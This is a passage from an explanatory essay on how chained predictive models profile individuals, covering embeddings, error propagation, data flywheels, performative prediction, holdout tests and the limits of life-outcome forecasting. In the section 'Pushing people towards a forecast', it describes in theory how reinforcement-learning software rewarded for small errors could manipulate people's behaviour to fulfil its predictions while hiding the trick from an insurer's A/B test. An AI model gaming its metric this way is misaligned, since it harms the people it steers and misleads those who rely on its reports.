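However, a better upstream model doesn't always produce a more useful embedding. *PALATE* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an embedding that the delivery company DoorDash calculates daily for each customer and uses in two advertising models, one for the home page and one for search. The embedding comes from a model that predicts where a customer will order next. Since most people keep returning to the same few restaurants, the researchers gave predictions of new restaurants nine times as much weight in training as predictions of familiar ones.

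This weighting made the upstream model worse at its own task. The share of future orders whose restaurant appeared in its top ten suggestions fell by 20.4% in relative terms. But the resulting embedding raised the home-page model's AUC by 0.59%, whereas an embedding from the more accurate, equally weighted model added almost nothing. The home-page model already used hundreds of counts of past clicks and orders, so it probably gained little from more information about familiar restaurants. These figures come from single training runs, but they suggest that an upstream model contributes most when it supplies information the next model lacks.

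### Errors in series

A chain can pass on errors as well as improvements. Suppose half of all people run, and a model correctly identifies whether someone runs 90% of the time. The shop then predicts that runners will open an email about a marathon and that other people won't. If the shop knew for certain who ran, this rule would also be right 90% of the time.

If the errors are independent, both steps are right for 81% of people. Both are wrong for another 1%, and these errors cancel out, for example when a non-runner is classified as a runner but opens the email anyway, so the chain is right for 82%. With five steps of the same accuracy it would be right for 66%, and with ten for only 55%, little better than chance.

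Most real chains lose less than this. The second model often receives a probability instead of a plain "yes" or "no", and it usually has other inputs. If one input is unreliable, training tends to give it little weight. The second model is less protected from errors when its labels are machine-made, because engineers may have no other answers to train or test it against.

Tsaprazlis and colleagues studied speech using podcast transcripts and speaker labels that were produced by several models. Software removed noisy recordings and background music, and two speech-recognition models transcribed the rest. The researchers kept only passages in which the two transcripts were at least 90% alike. Other models labelled the speakers' age group, sex and accent, mostly from the sound of their voices. To check these labels, three people listened to 50 recordings for each attribute. The majority's judgment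 matched the sex label in 98% of recordings, the accent label in 88% and the age label in 64%.

The study's tests compared pairs of speakers, so each correct answer depended on two labels. If labelling errors were independent, both labels would match the listeners' judgment in about 96% of pairs for sex, 77% for accent and 41% for age.

The listeners were also an imperfect standard, agreeing with one another about age in only 60% to 76% of cases. With only 50 recordings, the true rate of agreement between the label and the listeners' majority could plausibly be anywhere from 50% to 76%. The researchers averaged the predictions for many of a speaker's utterances, which reduced random errors but can't correct a consistent error, such as when a speaker always sounds older than he is.

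### Errors in parallel

Combining models works better when each makes its own estimate of the same fact. Suppose three models are each correct for 70% of people and their errors are independent. A majority vote is correct when all three models are (34.3% of people) or exactly two are (44.1%), for a total of 78.4%. With eleven such models, the vote would be correct for 92%. This is the strongest argument that models compound one another's accuracy.

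But models of the same person rarely make independent errors. If Nadia's husband shops through her account, every model that uses her purchases may be wrong about her in the same way. Suppose that for half of all people the three models rely on the same record and always give the same answer, while for the other half their errors are independent. The vote is right for 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 78.4% = 74.2% of people, so half the gain is lost. Adding more models like these could not raise this figure above 85%. Shared errors also weaken the check on the podcast transcripts, because two speech-recognition models may make the same mistakes with an unfamiliar accent.

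*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015) warns that improving one model can make a combination of models worse. For example, models A, B and C might each misjudge three of ten customers, with no customer misjudged by more than one model. A majority vote among them would be right about all ten. If engineers then improve C so that it misjudges only two customers, but A also misjudges one of these and B the other, the vote will be wrong about both. C's accuracy will have risen from 70% to 80%, while the vote's will have fallen from 100% to 80%.

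### Why a chain can't create information about a person

The *data-processing inequality*, a theorem from information theory, sets a limit on what any chain can achieve. Let *X* be a fact about Nadia, *D* her records and *Z* the output that a fixed chain of models calculates from those records alone. The theorem states that

*I*(*X*; *Z*) ≤ *I*(*X*; *D*)

where *I* is the *mutual information*, the average amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about the other. In other words, the output can't contain more information about the fact than the records did.

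In the marathon email example, half of all people will open the email, since half of them run, so there is 1 bit of uncertainty about whether a given person will open it. Knowing for certain whether that person runs would remove 0.53 bits. The model's estimate of whether they run removes only 0.32 bits, and no later model can recover the other 0.21 bits from that estimate alone.

A chain can still improve predictions, because the theorem limits how much information Nadia's records contain, not how well a model uses it. A model can predict little from two visits to a shoe's page until it has learned what thousands of other customers did after two visits. The model's parameters carry this knowledge from one task to the next. An upstream model may also have records of Nadia that the next model lacks, and the chain then gives the next model access to more data.

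Zheng and colleagues tested how much a teacher model's output adds to a person's raw records. They used public data on 25 million occasions when the Chinese shopping site Taobao showed someone an advertisement. They gave student models the raw history of advertisements, the teacher's embeddings of that history, or both, and measured the AUC of their click predictions.

| Added to the student's inputs | Student as large as the teacher | Student with embeddings one-sixteenth the size |
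|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5932 | 0.5843 |
| Raw history | 0.6302 | 0.6186 |
| Teacher's embeddings | 0.6319 | 0.6233 |
| Both | 0.6362 | 0.6305 |

The raw history alone provided 96% of the improvement that the teacher's embeddings did for the large student, and 88% for the small one. Most of the benefit therefore came from data about the person, but the teacher's processing mattered more for the small student, which had less capacity to interpret the data itself. The teacher probably contributes more in Meta's own system, where the large models learn from a wider range of data than the small ones receive.

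Joining two sources can reveal more than either does separately. In *Data Fusion Challenges Privacy*, Erdélyi, Erdélyi and Kempa-Liehr (2023) simulated voters for whom an index of social media behaviour was useless for predicting their votes. When combined with a demographic index from another database, the first index helped to predict how a person would vote and whose vote a small change in behaviour might reverse. The researchers designed the simulation to have this property, so it shows only that such cases are possible.

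A simpler example is Nadia's purchase of running shoes in size 44. Neither the size of the shoes nor the fact that Nadia takes size 38 shows whether they are a gift, but together they make a gift very likely. If the shop didn't know Nadia's size, a model could estimate it from her other purchases. This is probably the best example of models reinforcing each other, and it is consistent with the theorem because all the information comes from Nadia's records.

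None of these chains feeds back to improve its first model. Zheng and colleagues suggest that a large model could use its own stored embeddings to create "a self-improving loop", but only as future work. Such embeddings might summarise Nadia's past more conveniently, but they would contain no facts about her that weren't in the data the model had already processed.

### From a few labelled people to everyone

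Chaining models extends predictions to more people much more easily than it makes those predictions more accurate. A model needs labels for some people during training, but it can then make predictions about anyone with the same kind of input data. In the study of Facebook Likes, a model trained on the 1,350 volunteers with intelligence scores could estimate the intelligence of about 43 times as many volunteers, and of any other user whose Likes were public.

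The political consultancy Cambridge Analytica used this approach before the 2016 American election. As Erdélyi and colleagues recount, it paid roughly 300,000 people to answer a personality questionnaire and give an app access to their Facebook accounts. The app also collected data about their friends. The company then trained a model to predict the questionnaire results from Facebook data. It could apply the model to any voter whose data it had, even one who had refused to take the questionnaire, because other people's answers had provided the labels.

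The predictions do not become more accurate as they spread, and may well become less accurate because people who answer questionnaires for money can differ from those who don't.

Adding another model to the chain can extend predictions to people who never produced the original kind of input. Software trained on speakers of known age can label the ages of thousands of podcasters from their voices. Engineers could then train a second model to predict those labels from transcripts and apply it to people who have only written text. Tsaprazlis and colleagues used their labels only to test language models, and the near-chance results for age suggest that this chain would work badly.

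*Lookalike audiences* make a business of the same principle. One common way to build them has four steps:

1. The shop uploads a *seed list* of past buyers, and the platform matches them to its own users.
2. The platform retrieves the embeddings of these users and of a random sample of other users.
3. It trains a small model to tell the two groups apart.
4. It uses this model to score all its users and places the highest-scoring ones in the audience.

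Suppose 1% of a platform's 10 million users would buy the shoe. A random selection of 100,000 users would contain about 1,000 buyers. If a lookalike audience of the same size contained 4,000, it would be four times as useful to the shop, even though 96% of its members would not buy the shoe.

The seed list can itself come from a model. The sports shop's purchase model flagged 80 customers as likely buyers, of whom 30 went on to buy. If the shop used all 80 as its seed list before it knew who would buy, the platform would look for people who resembled those 80, with no way of knowing which 50 the model had got wrong.

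### Hidden dependencies and stale signals

When models depend on one another, engineers cannot change one in isolation. Sculley and colleagues at Google call this "Changing Anything Changes Everything". Suppose a model overestimates every customer's age by five years, and a model that predicts purchases learns from these estimates and adjusts to the error. If engineers then correct the age model, the purchase model will receive ages five years lower than those it learned from, and its predictions may get worse even though the ages are now correct.

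The danger is greater when a model's owners don't know that another system uses its output. Sculley and colleagues call such systems *undeclared consumers*. The sports shop might save its purchase scores in a log, where another team finds them and uses them to decide who may pay in instalments. If the marketing team later changes how it calculates the scores, some customers may lose the option to pay in instalments without either team understanding why. Correcting a mistake about Nadia also becomes harder. Changing her record doesn't update the copies of her old scores in other systems, and any model that has learned from the error has to be retrained.

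A *correction cascade* arises when engineers adapt an existing model instead of building a new one. The shop might add a small correction to its running-shoe model to predict sales of hiking boots, and another on top of that for children's boots. Each correction is fitted to the errors of the model beneath it, so improving the original model can make both boot models worse. Eventually, improving any one model may make the whole system worse. Sculley and colleagues recommend extending the original model to handle all the cases, or accepting the extra work of a separate one.

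They also recommend restricting access to predictions, so that other teams have to declare their use. Software can record which models use which data and check that record before anyone changes or deletes a source. Engineers can remove inputs one at a time to find those that add risk but almost no accuracy. This advice draws on experience, not controlled tests. The problems have persisted, and *On AI Safety and Security Technical Debt in Engineering AI-Enabled Systems* (2026), a review of such risks, still lists correction cascades and entanglement between models.

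Another remedy is to freeze a copy of the upstream model until engineers have tested its replacement. Zheng and colleagues found evidence for this in their Taobao experiment. The student's AUC was 0.6344 when they kept the teacher fixed and 0.6311 when they replaced it with a freshly trained version for each new portion of the data, even though the newer teachers made better predictions. The numbers in the embeddings had changed meaning between versions, so Nadia's older embeddings were no longer comparable with her newer ones.

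A frozen model gradually goes out of date. Meta found that delayed predictions from its large "teacher" models could make the smaller "student" models less accurate over time. It now uses a small component called a Student Adapter, which compares the teacher's predictions with the latest real outcomes and corrects them before the student learns from them. DoorDash does not let its ranking models alter the customer embeddings, but it recalculates the embeddings every day. The Taobao experiment covered only a few days, and Zheng and colleagues leave open how old a teacher can become before replacing it does more good than harm.

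## How predictions change the data that later models learn from

An improvement in one of Meta's models can reach hundreds of others, but the chain doesn't carry it back to the first model. It can still affect the first model through what engineers call a *feedback loop*, in which predictions change what people see or do and so change the data used for later training.

Predictions change the data that later models learn from in two feedback loops. In the first, better predictions attract more users, whose records improve the predictions further. Businesses call this the *data flywheel*. In the second, a prediction changes the behaviour it is about. If the sports shop predicts that Nadia will buy the shoe, it may send her a discount code, and if she then buys the shoe, the shop records a correct prediction. This second loop can make a model look more accurate even if it has no more information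 about anyone.

### Do more data keep helping?

The flywheel works only if extra data keep improving predictions. Two companies published apparently conflicting evidence on this in 2026. Dou and colleagues at Ant Group increased one quantity at a time and measured how well the resulting embeddings of Alipay users worked in later classification tasks.

| What they increased | Range | What they held fixed | Where gains flattened |
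|---|---|---|---|
| Number of users | 10 to 100 million | 180 days of history, about 0.1 billion parameters | About 30 million |
| Length of history | 30 to 120 days | 100 million users | About 60 days |
| Size of the model | 0.05 to 0.4 billion parameters | 100 million users, 180 days of history | About 0.2 billion |

The largest model still had the lowest loss in pre-training, but it was hardly any better at the later tasks. The researchers attribute this to repetition in payment histories. Compressing the histories into codes restored some of the gains, so part of the flattening came from the form of the data. Compressed and raw histories did about equally well at first, but the compressed ones did better from around 64 days or 12 million users.

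Meta, by contrast, reports that its advertising models improve steadily with more computation and show "no signs of saturation". The relationship is log-linear, so each tenfold increase in computation brings the same improvement. Xiong and colleagues put this improvement at roughly 0.1% lower normalised entropy for the offline user model. Returns diminish here too, because the second 0.1% takes ten times as much computation as the first.

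The two companies increased different things. Xiong and colleagues trained each version on 30 billion examples and varied the model's shape, the length of the histories and the description of each event. They did not vary the number of users, so their results can't show that more users would help, which the flywheel requires.

The two companies also measured success differently. Ant Group averaged its scores over 50 varied tasks, applying a simple classifier to finished embeddings. Meta tested its models on the advertising predictions it had trained them to make, and it counts a 0.02% improvement on those as meaningful. Gains that small would probably not be visible on Ant Group's charts.

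Meta's data also differed: its histories mix advertisements people saw with purchases they made, and include descriptions of the text and images. Going from one layer to four lowered normalised entropy by 0.118% with these descriptions, but by only 0.07% when items had just identification numbers. Xiong and colleagues found that returns diminished quickly in the second case. Both teams found that the information in each event matters as much as the number of events.

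Ant Group's method may also have exaggerated the flattening. Xiong and colleagues found that a model with too few numbers per event gained little from extra layers, so a test that increases only one quantity can be misleading. Dou and colleagues varied the number of users on a model with only half as many parameters as the point where they later found that size stopped mattering. A larger model might have learned more from the additional users.

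### Returns to data in search and retail

Search engines are a better test of the whole flywheel, because economists have measured both how data improve search results and how better results attract users.

*How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?* (Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with Cliqz, a small German search engine. Cliqz kept its algorithm fixed and varied only the amount of data from past searches. Human assessors then rated the results without knowing where they came from. More data improved the results substantially for rare queries but hardly at all for popular ones, for which Cliqz was already about as good as Google. Rare queries made up 74% of the traffic.

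In a randomised trial in China, Lei, Chen and Sen (2026, *Trade-Offs in Leveraging External Data Capabilities*) studied a smaller search engine that used the market leader's data for its search suggestions. When the engine lost access to that data, the click rate on suggestions fell by 4.6%, according to Klein and colleagues. They also describe a 2019 study by Patrick Bajari and co-workers, which found that Amazon's retail predictions improved as its data covered a longer period, but by smaller and smaller amounts.

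Data about many people and data about each person can also reinforce each other. *Complementarities in learning from data* (Schäfer and Sapi, 2023) used Yahoo searches to show that an algorithm learned more efficiently across users when it had more data on each user. Studies that vary only the number of users or only the amount of data per user may therefore underestimate the advantage of a large platform whose users log in for years.

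In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) followed 43,991 search terms that were new to Bing's records and measured how the click rate on the top result changed as searches accumulated. The rate rose by around half a percentage point each time the number of searches doubled. They estimated that access to Google's data would raise Bing's overall click rate from 23.5% to 24.8%.

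Researchers paid some Google users to try Bing for two weeks to find out whether quality attracts users. For some of them, a browser extension reversed the order of Bing's ordinary results. These people noticed that the results were less relevant, but Bing's market share among them was only 3.4 percentage points lower. That difference could be due to chance, though the experiment can't rule out a loss of up to 9 points.

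These estimates imply a weak feedback loop. If Bing got 1% more searches, its click rate would rise by less than a hundredth of a percentage point. That improvement would have to attract another 1% of searches to keep the loop going at the same strength, but reversing the results had no clear effect on how many people used Bing. In a simulation, giving Bing Google's data left Google's share of American desktop searches at 88.9%. Unfamiliarity with Bing mattered more, since 33% of the Google users who had been paid $10 to switch chose to stay with Bing after the payments ended.

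Allcott and colleagues call their analysis of data more speculative than the rest of their study. Microsoft supplied the search logs and had previously employed three of the researchers. A fourth has done litigation consulting for Google.

The results from Cliqz are compatible with a weak flywheel at Bing. If returns to data are logarithmic, a company's potential gain depends on how many times its data would have to double to match the leader's. Bing has about an eighth of Google's share of American desktop searches, which puts it about three doublings behind. A newcomer with a thousandth of Google's data would be about ten doublings behind. Klein and colleagues measured the quality of search results, not market share, and they consider access to data necessary for more competition but probably not sufficient.

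### Pushing people towards a forecast

In the second loop, a company can reduce its prediction errors by changing people's behaviour and leaving the model as it is. Shmueli and Tafti (2020), in *How to "Improve" Prediction Using Behavior Modification*, work out what this does to the error. The expected squared error of a prediction normally has three parts:

error = noise + bias² + variance

Noise is the variation among people with the same records. Bias is what these people do on average minus what the model predicts on average. Variance is how much the predictions would change if engineers had trained the model on a different sample. If the company makes a prediction and then pushes people towards it, the formula becomes

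error = noise after the push + (effect of the push + bias)² + variance

Shmueli and Tafti imagine a ride-sharing platform that wants to sell risk scores to a car insurer. The platform measures risk by how much drivers use its app while driving, predicts this for the following week, and then changes how many notifications it sends them. Suppose a certain kind of driver uses the app for 10 minutes a week while driving, but the model predicts 14, so the bias is −4. With a noise of 9 and a variance of 1, the errors are as follows.

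| What the platform does | Noise | (Push + bias)² | Variance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9 | (0 − 4)² = 16 | 1 | 26 |
| Adds 3 minutes of use | 9 | (3 − 4)² = 1 | 1 | 11 |
| Adds 3 minutes and makes drivers more alike | 4 | (3 − 4)² = 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Adds 9 minutes | 9 | (9 − 4)² = 25 | 1 | 35 |

A push of 3 minutes cuts the squared error by more than half without changing the model's parameters. It also makes the drivers more dangerous, which is the opposite of what the insurer wants. Once the insurer has bought the scores, the error will be 26 for any driver the platform does not push.

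The insurer is unlikely to notice the trick with an ordinary A/B test, which randomly assigns drivers to two groups and treats each group differently. Drivers whom the platform has pushed will be equally common in both groups, so the effect of the push cancels out when the insurer compares the groups.

A platform could do this unintentionally. In *reinforcement learning*, software tries out actions and learns to repeat those that earn the most reward. If engineers reward it for small prediction errors, it may learn to change people's behaviour. Shmueli and Tafti present a theory, with no evidence that any platform has done this. They describe software that is generally rewarded for clicks or other responses, but they quote the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that software rewarded for clicks also benefits from making people more predictable.

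### Performative prediction

Predictions can change outcomes even when nobody wants to make them come true. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction *performative* if it influences what it predicts. For example, a bank may charge an applicant a high interest rate because its model predicts a high risk of default, and the higher payments then make default more likely. A prediction can also prevent the outcome it predicts, as when a bank blocks a payment that its model has flagged as fraud.

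Perdomo and colleagues let the data depend on the model, whereas the usual theory of machine learning assumes that the data come from a fixed source. They write *D*(*θ*) for the distribution of data that results when a company uses a model with parameters *θ*. Retraining finds the parameters that best fit the data produced under the previous model. A model is *performatively stable* if it is the best fit to the data that result from its own use, so that retraining returns the same model.

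One of their examples can be applied to the sports shop. Suppose half of the customers are runners, and that without any influence from the shop, 70% of the runners and 30% of the others would open its newsletter. The shop displays the newsletter more prominently to customers with a higher predicted probability of opening it. As a result, each percentage point by which a prediction exceeds 50% raises the customer's real probability of opening it by 0.2 points, and each point below 50% lowers it by 0.2.

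The first model predicts a 70% chance that a runner will open the newsletter. Once the shop uses it, 74% of runners do. The retrained model predicts 74%, and 74.8% open it. With further retraining, the figures soon settle at 75%, the stable point. Non-runners settle at 25%. The average squared error has fallen from 0.21 to 0.1875, although the model still uses only whether a person runs. It has become more accurate because the two groups now behave more differently.

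The model with the smallest squared error, 0.183, is different from the stable model. It would predict 83.3% for runners, of whom 76.7% would open the newsletter. Its exaggerated predictions would move people's chances of opening the newsletter further from 50%, making them easier to predict, and this would reduce the error by more than the exaggeration adds. A company that chose its model only by the error it measures in use would therefore have a reason to prefer exaggerated predictions.

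A model may keep changing each time it is retrained. According to *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), repeated retraining is certain to reach a single stable point if *ε* < *γ*/*β*. Here *ε* measures how strongly the data respond to a change in the model, while *γ* and *β* describe the shape of the loss function, the formula for the penalty on errors. If people react too strongly, this is not guaranteed. For example, a navigation app could fill a road by sending everyone to it because it was predicted to be empty, then send everyone to another road the next day.

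A stable model can also be much worse than the best one. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs cases in which the gap is arbitrarily large, and describes one in which retraining leads to the worst model. The company may see no sign of this, because a stable model appears optimal on the data its own predictions have shaped, as *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) points out.

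### Do recommendations make people more alike?

What a company displays affects what people do. *An engine not a camera* (2024) measured how clicks on Google's first six results changed with their order. Xiong and colleagues report that in Meta's live tests, purchases and other actions that advertisers wanted rose by 4.3% on Facebook's feed and Reels, its short videos, when the company introduced its larger user model. Later models then learn from histories that include these actions and the advertisements that earlier models selected.

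It is less clear whether recommendations make people more alike. Lee and Hosanagar (2019), in *How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?*, analysed a randomised experiment at a large North American retailer. Recommendations based on what similar customers had bought or viewed concentrated sales on fewer products. But individual customers did not always buy a narrower range. They could try more kinds of product than before and still end up buying the same things as one another.

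A trial at Spotify had the opposite result. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) compared podcast recommendations based on each person's music with a list of podcasts popular in that person's demographic group. The personalised recommendations increased listening by about 29%. They made each listener's choices about 12% less diverse, but diversity across all users rose by about 6%. Part of the contrast with the earlier result may come from the comparison used, since a list of popular podcasts itself makes people's listening more alike.

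Neither experiment tested whether people became easier for a model to predict afterwards. The Spotify result makes this plausible, because someone who listens to fewer kinds of podcast should be more predictable. Their tastes may not have changed, though, since their old habits may return when the recommendations stop.

Changes in people's beliefs are harder to find. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) cut content from politically like-minded sources by roughly a third in the feeds of about 23,000 users. After three months, they found no measurable effect on political attitudes, including polarisation. A feed can therefore change what people see and click without detectably changing what they believe, at least over a few months.

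### Telling a good forecast from an induced one

A company can separate the two by not acting on its predictions for some people. Suppose the shop has 10,000 customers who, like Nadia, have a predicted probability of 0.40 of buying the shoe. It sends a discount code to 9,000 of them and withholds it from a *holdout group* of 1,000, chosen at random. Of the customers who get the code, 3,600 (40%) buy the shoe, as predicted. In the holdout group, 280 (28%) buy it.

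From the holdout group, the shop learns that the code accounts for 12 of the 40 percentage points, and that the model overestimates how many customers would buy the shoe without a code. If the shop had no holdout group, the forecast would look perfect. If about 400 people in the holdout group had bought the shoe, the forecast would have been right with or without the code, and the shop would have wasted money on the code. The insurer in Shmueli and Tafti's example needs the same kind of test, but only the platform can run it, because only the platform can choose at random which drivers not to push.

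*Random exposure* solves a related problem: a company learns mostly about what it chooses to show. Suppose the shop has room for one product on its home page. Over 1,000 visits, it shows the shoe with a probability of 0.9 and a tent with a probability of 0.1. The shoe appears 900 times and gets 90 clicks, while the tent appears 100 times and gets 15. A model that only counted clicks would favour the shoe. Dividing each product's clicks by its probability of being shown gives 100 for the shoe and 150 for the tent, the number of clicks each would get if the shop always showed it. This correction works only if every product has some chance of appearing and the shop records that chance.

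Both methods cost money. The shop loses sales when it withholds useful codes or shows poor recommendations, and a lender that approved random applicants to find out who repays would lose far more. Holdout groups are also imperfect, because their members may have formed habits under earlier recommendations and may copy friends who still receive them. To measure what people would do without any recommendations, a company would have to keep the same people in the group for a long time, and even then other companies' models would still influence them.

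Outsiders can run some of these experiments without the platform's help, as Allcott and colleagues did when their browser extension reordered Bing's results. They can measure how people react to a changed page, but they usually don't have access to the platform's forecasts, so they can't compare the two.

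## How accurate the models are about one person

A forecast can pass a fair test and still be wrong about most of the people it flags. This is common when the trait or action being predicted is rare, and the forecast can still be profitable.

### A good model of a rare trait

Suppose 2% of the sports shop's 100,000 customers are pregnant, and the shop wants to sell them maternity running clothes. Its model flags 80% of the pregnant customers (its recall) and 10% of everyone else (its *false-positive rate*).

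| | Pregnant | Not pregnant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,600 | 9,800 | 11,400 |
| Not flagged | 400 | 88,200 | 88,600 |
| Total | 2,000 | 98,000 | 100,000 |

Only 1,600 of the 11,400 flagged customers are pregnant, so the precision is 14%, and about six out of seven flags are wrong.

The flagged group is useful as a mailing list, however, because pregnant customers are seven times as common in it as in a random group. Suppose a letter costs 1 euro and each pregnant recipient brings in 10 euros on average. Writing to every customer would lose the shop 80,000 euros, while writing only to the flagged ones would earn it 4,600 euros.

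The precision is low because pregnancy is rare. A flag multiplies the odds that a customer is pregnant by 0.8/0.1 = 8, whatever they were before. If 2% of customers are pregnant, a flagged customer has a 14% chance of being pregnant, but if half of them were, the chance would be 89%. For half of the flags to be right when 2% of customers are pregnant, the shop would have to cut the false-positive rate from 10% to about 1.6% while still flagging 80% of pregnant customers.

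### Ranking, calibration and certainty

A model *ranks* people well if those with the trait tend to get higher scores than those without it, which is what AUC measures. It is *calibrated* if its probabilities match how often people have the trait, so that about 14% of those given a 14% probability have it. A model can do one without the other. If 2% of customers are pregnant, a model that gives every customer a 2% probability of being pregnant is calibrated but useless for ranking. Dividing all of a good model's probabilities by ten keeps the ranking the same but makes the probabilities far too low.

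A model that ranks people well and is well calibrated may still not provide *certainty about an individual*, which requires probabilities close to 0 or 1. The shop's estimate of a 0.40 probability that Nadia will buy the shoe may be perfectly calibrated, but the shop still doesn't know whether she will buy it. An advertiser who contacts the top 10,000 people on a list needs only a good ranking. A lender that sets interest rates according to risk also needs calibration. Anyone who treats the prediction as a fact about Nadia is assuming certainty.

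### The Fragile Families Challenge

In 2017, researchers held the Fragile Families Challenge, a competition to find out how well anyone could predict the course of individual lives (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020, *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*). It used a long-running study of families who had a child in a large American city around 2000. Entrants received 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families, collected through interviews, tests and home visits between the child's birth and age nine.

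Participants had to predict six outcomes at age 15: the child's school grades and perseverance, the household's material hardship, whether the family was evicted, whether the main carer was laid off, and whether the carer took part in job training. The organisers released these outcomes for half the families and kept the rest for testing. Valid entries came from 160 teams, many of which used machine learning.

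The organisers scored the entries with *R*², which is 0 for always predicting the average and 1 for perfect predictions. The best scores were about 0.2 for hardship and grades and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. With an *R*² of 0.2, the typical error was only about 11% smaller than if the team had predicted the average for everyone. With an *R*² of 0.05, it was 2.5% smaller.

A model with a low *R*² can still be useful for predicting rare events. The shop's pregnancy model would score only about 0.10, even if it gave calibrated probabilities of 14% to flagged customers and 0.5% to the rest. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach...* points out that scores are hard to compare between events with different frequencies. In the training data, for example, 23% of carers had taken part in job training and 21% had been laid off, but only 6% of families had been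 evicted.

The organisers built a simple model with just four variables for comparison: the mother's race or ethnicity, marital status and education at the child's birth, and an earlier measure of the outcome or something closely related to it. This model did only slightly worse than the best entries and better than many others. The teams' predictions were closer to one another than to the true outcomes, so combining them did not substantially improve accuracy. For eviction, layoff and job training, the errors were largest for families that had experienced the event.

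### Why life outcomes resist prediction

Sara McLanahan, one of the organisers, said the results could mean either that luck plays a major role in people's lives or that social scientists' theories lack some important variables (Princeton SPIA, 2020).

To investigate this, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, interviewed 40 of the families about the children's grades. They divide the expected squared error into two parts:

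E[(*Y* − *f*(*X*))²] = E[Var(*Y* | *X*)] + E[(*f*(*X*) − E[*Y* | *X*])²]

Here *Y* is the child's grade average, *X* is everything recorded about the child, and *f*(*X*) is the prediction. The first part, *irreducible error*, comes from differences in grades among children with identical records, which Shmueli and Tafti call noise. The second part, *learning error*, combines bias and variance. A better algorithm can reduce only learning error.

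The interviews suggested three sources of irreducible error. First, some important events happened after the last measurement. One girl dropped out of school after her father died and her mother became depressed. A boy at an online school had a predicted average of 3.15 out of 4 but reported 1.75 for a term in which he studied in the basement and often played video games. Second, the survey missed some influences, such as an elderly neighbour who got one girl ready for school each morning. Third, it measured others too crudely. A girl who fought physically with her mother could only tick "not very close", the same answer as children with much milder problems.

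The researchers developed these explanations after the grades were known. They chose many of the children because the best model had predicted their grades badly, and a long interview with almost any family will produce a plausible reason for a bad prediction. They reduced the risk of false explanations by not telling the main interviewer the predicted or actual grades.

Adding variables reduces irreducible error but makes learning harder, because fewer people share any particular combination of values. Learning error falls when the data include more people, but irreducible error stays the same. Lundberg and colleagues expect better predictions when an earlier value of the outcome is a good guide to the later one, or when the forecast covers a very short time, such as a day.

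### Newer tests

*Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds...* (Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the six outcomes were unusually difficult to predict. It used the same study to predict 484 outcomes at age 15, training up to 15,160 models for each. The median *R*² was 0.03, and for 31% of the outcomes the selected models did no better than predicting the average. The median gain in *R*² over a single-variable model was 0.01.

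The exceptions fit Lundberg and colleagues' expectation about earlier values. The most predictable outcomes included whether the child's biological parents were married to each other (0.63), the child's height (0.62) and household income (0.53). A model that used only sex and height relative to other children at age nine predicted height about as well as the best complex model. Cantrell and colleagues used standard machine-learning methods, so their results don't show what newer methods could achieve.

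Some newer methods were tested in PreFer, a Dutch competition in which 147 researchers predicted who would have a child between 2021 and 2023. *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. Entrants used data up to 2020 on residents aged 18 to 45, from either a survey or official registers covering the whole population. The main score was *F1*, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for perfect predictions.

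| Best model | Official registers | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| People in the training data | About 4 million | 987 with known outcomes |
| Share who had a child | 15% | 22% |
| Precision | 55% | 91% |
| Recall | 64% | 66% |
| F1 | 0.59 | 0.76 |

Births are much more common than the pregnancies in the shop's example, but 45% of the register model's positive predictions were still wrong. If only 2% of people had a child and the model's error rates stayed the same, about 87% of those predictions would be wrong.

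Part of the survey's advantage came from its higher share of parents. With that share reduced to 15%, the survey's F1 score fell to 0.63, though this figure is imprecise because the test included fewer than 400 people. Unlike the registers, the survey also asked people whether and when they intended to have children. A model that used only this answer scored 0.64 on the original sample. When Sivak and colleagues removed the question from two of the stronger models, performance dropped substantially, so years of other survey answers could not replace it.

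A fine-tuned language model and a version of life2vec, the model of Danish life histories, both scored 0.57 on the registers, slightly lower than a conventional method that combines many decision trees. The five best register models all missed the same 21% of people who had a child. Training on more than about 100,000 people improved the results only slightly.

Sivak and colleagues also estimated how much of the error was due to chance. They simulated people whose age, partnership and intentions were fully known, but whose conceptions, miscarriages and contraceptive failures were partly random. The best possible F1 for the register population was between 0.88 and 0.96. Biological chance therefore explains some of the gap between 0.59 and 1, but most of the gap must come from missing data, imperfect methods or other kinds of chance, such as a couple's unexpected separation.

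Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *LifeSentence*, had more success with a language model. They fine-tuned it on the life histories of about 65,000 people in a German survey and asked it to predict a person's next life event and their age at the time. It named the right event in 61.6% of cases and got both the event and the age right in 35.3%, compared with 58.2% and 15.0% for a decision-tree method. Most of the improvement was in timing. The task is easier than it may seem, because the model doesn't have to predict whether another event will happen. Some events are also almost certain to follow the previous one, such as the end of military service after its start.

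### What the 93% limit on movement measures

*Limits of Predictability in Human Mobility* (Song, Qu and colleagues, 2010) found a "93% potential predictability" in where people are. Northeastern University's article on the study, *Human behavior is 93 percent predictable, research shows* (2010), reports that the data covered 50,000 mobile phone users over three months. The headline overstates the finding, because the study covered only people's locations and no model had achieved 93%.

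The figure is an upper limit, like the one that Bagrow and colleagues later estimated for people's words. The researchers first estimate the *entropy* of a person's movements, *S*, which is the uncertainty in bits about the next location given all the earlier ones. They then find the highest possible share of correct predictions, Π, from a formula based on Fano's inequality:

*S* = −Π log₂ Π − (1 − Π) log₂(1 − Π) + (1 − Π) log₂(*N* − 1)

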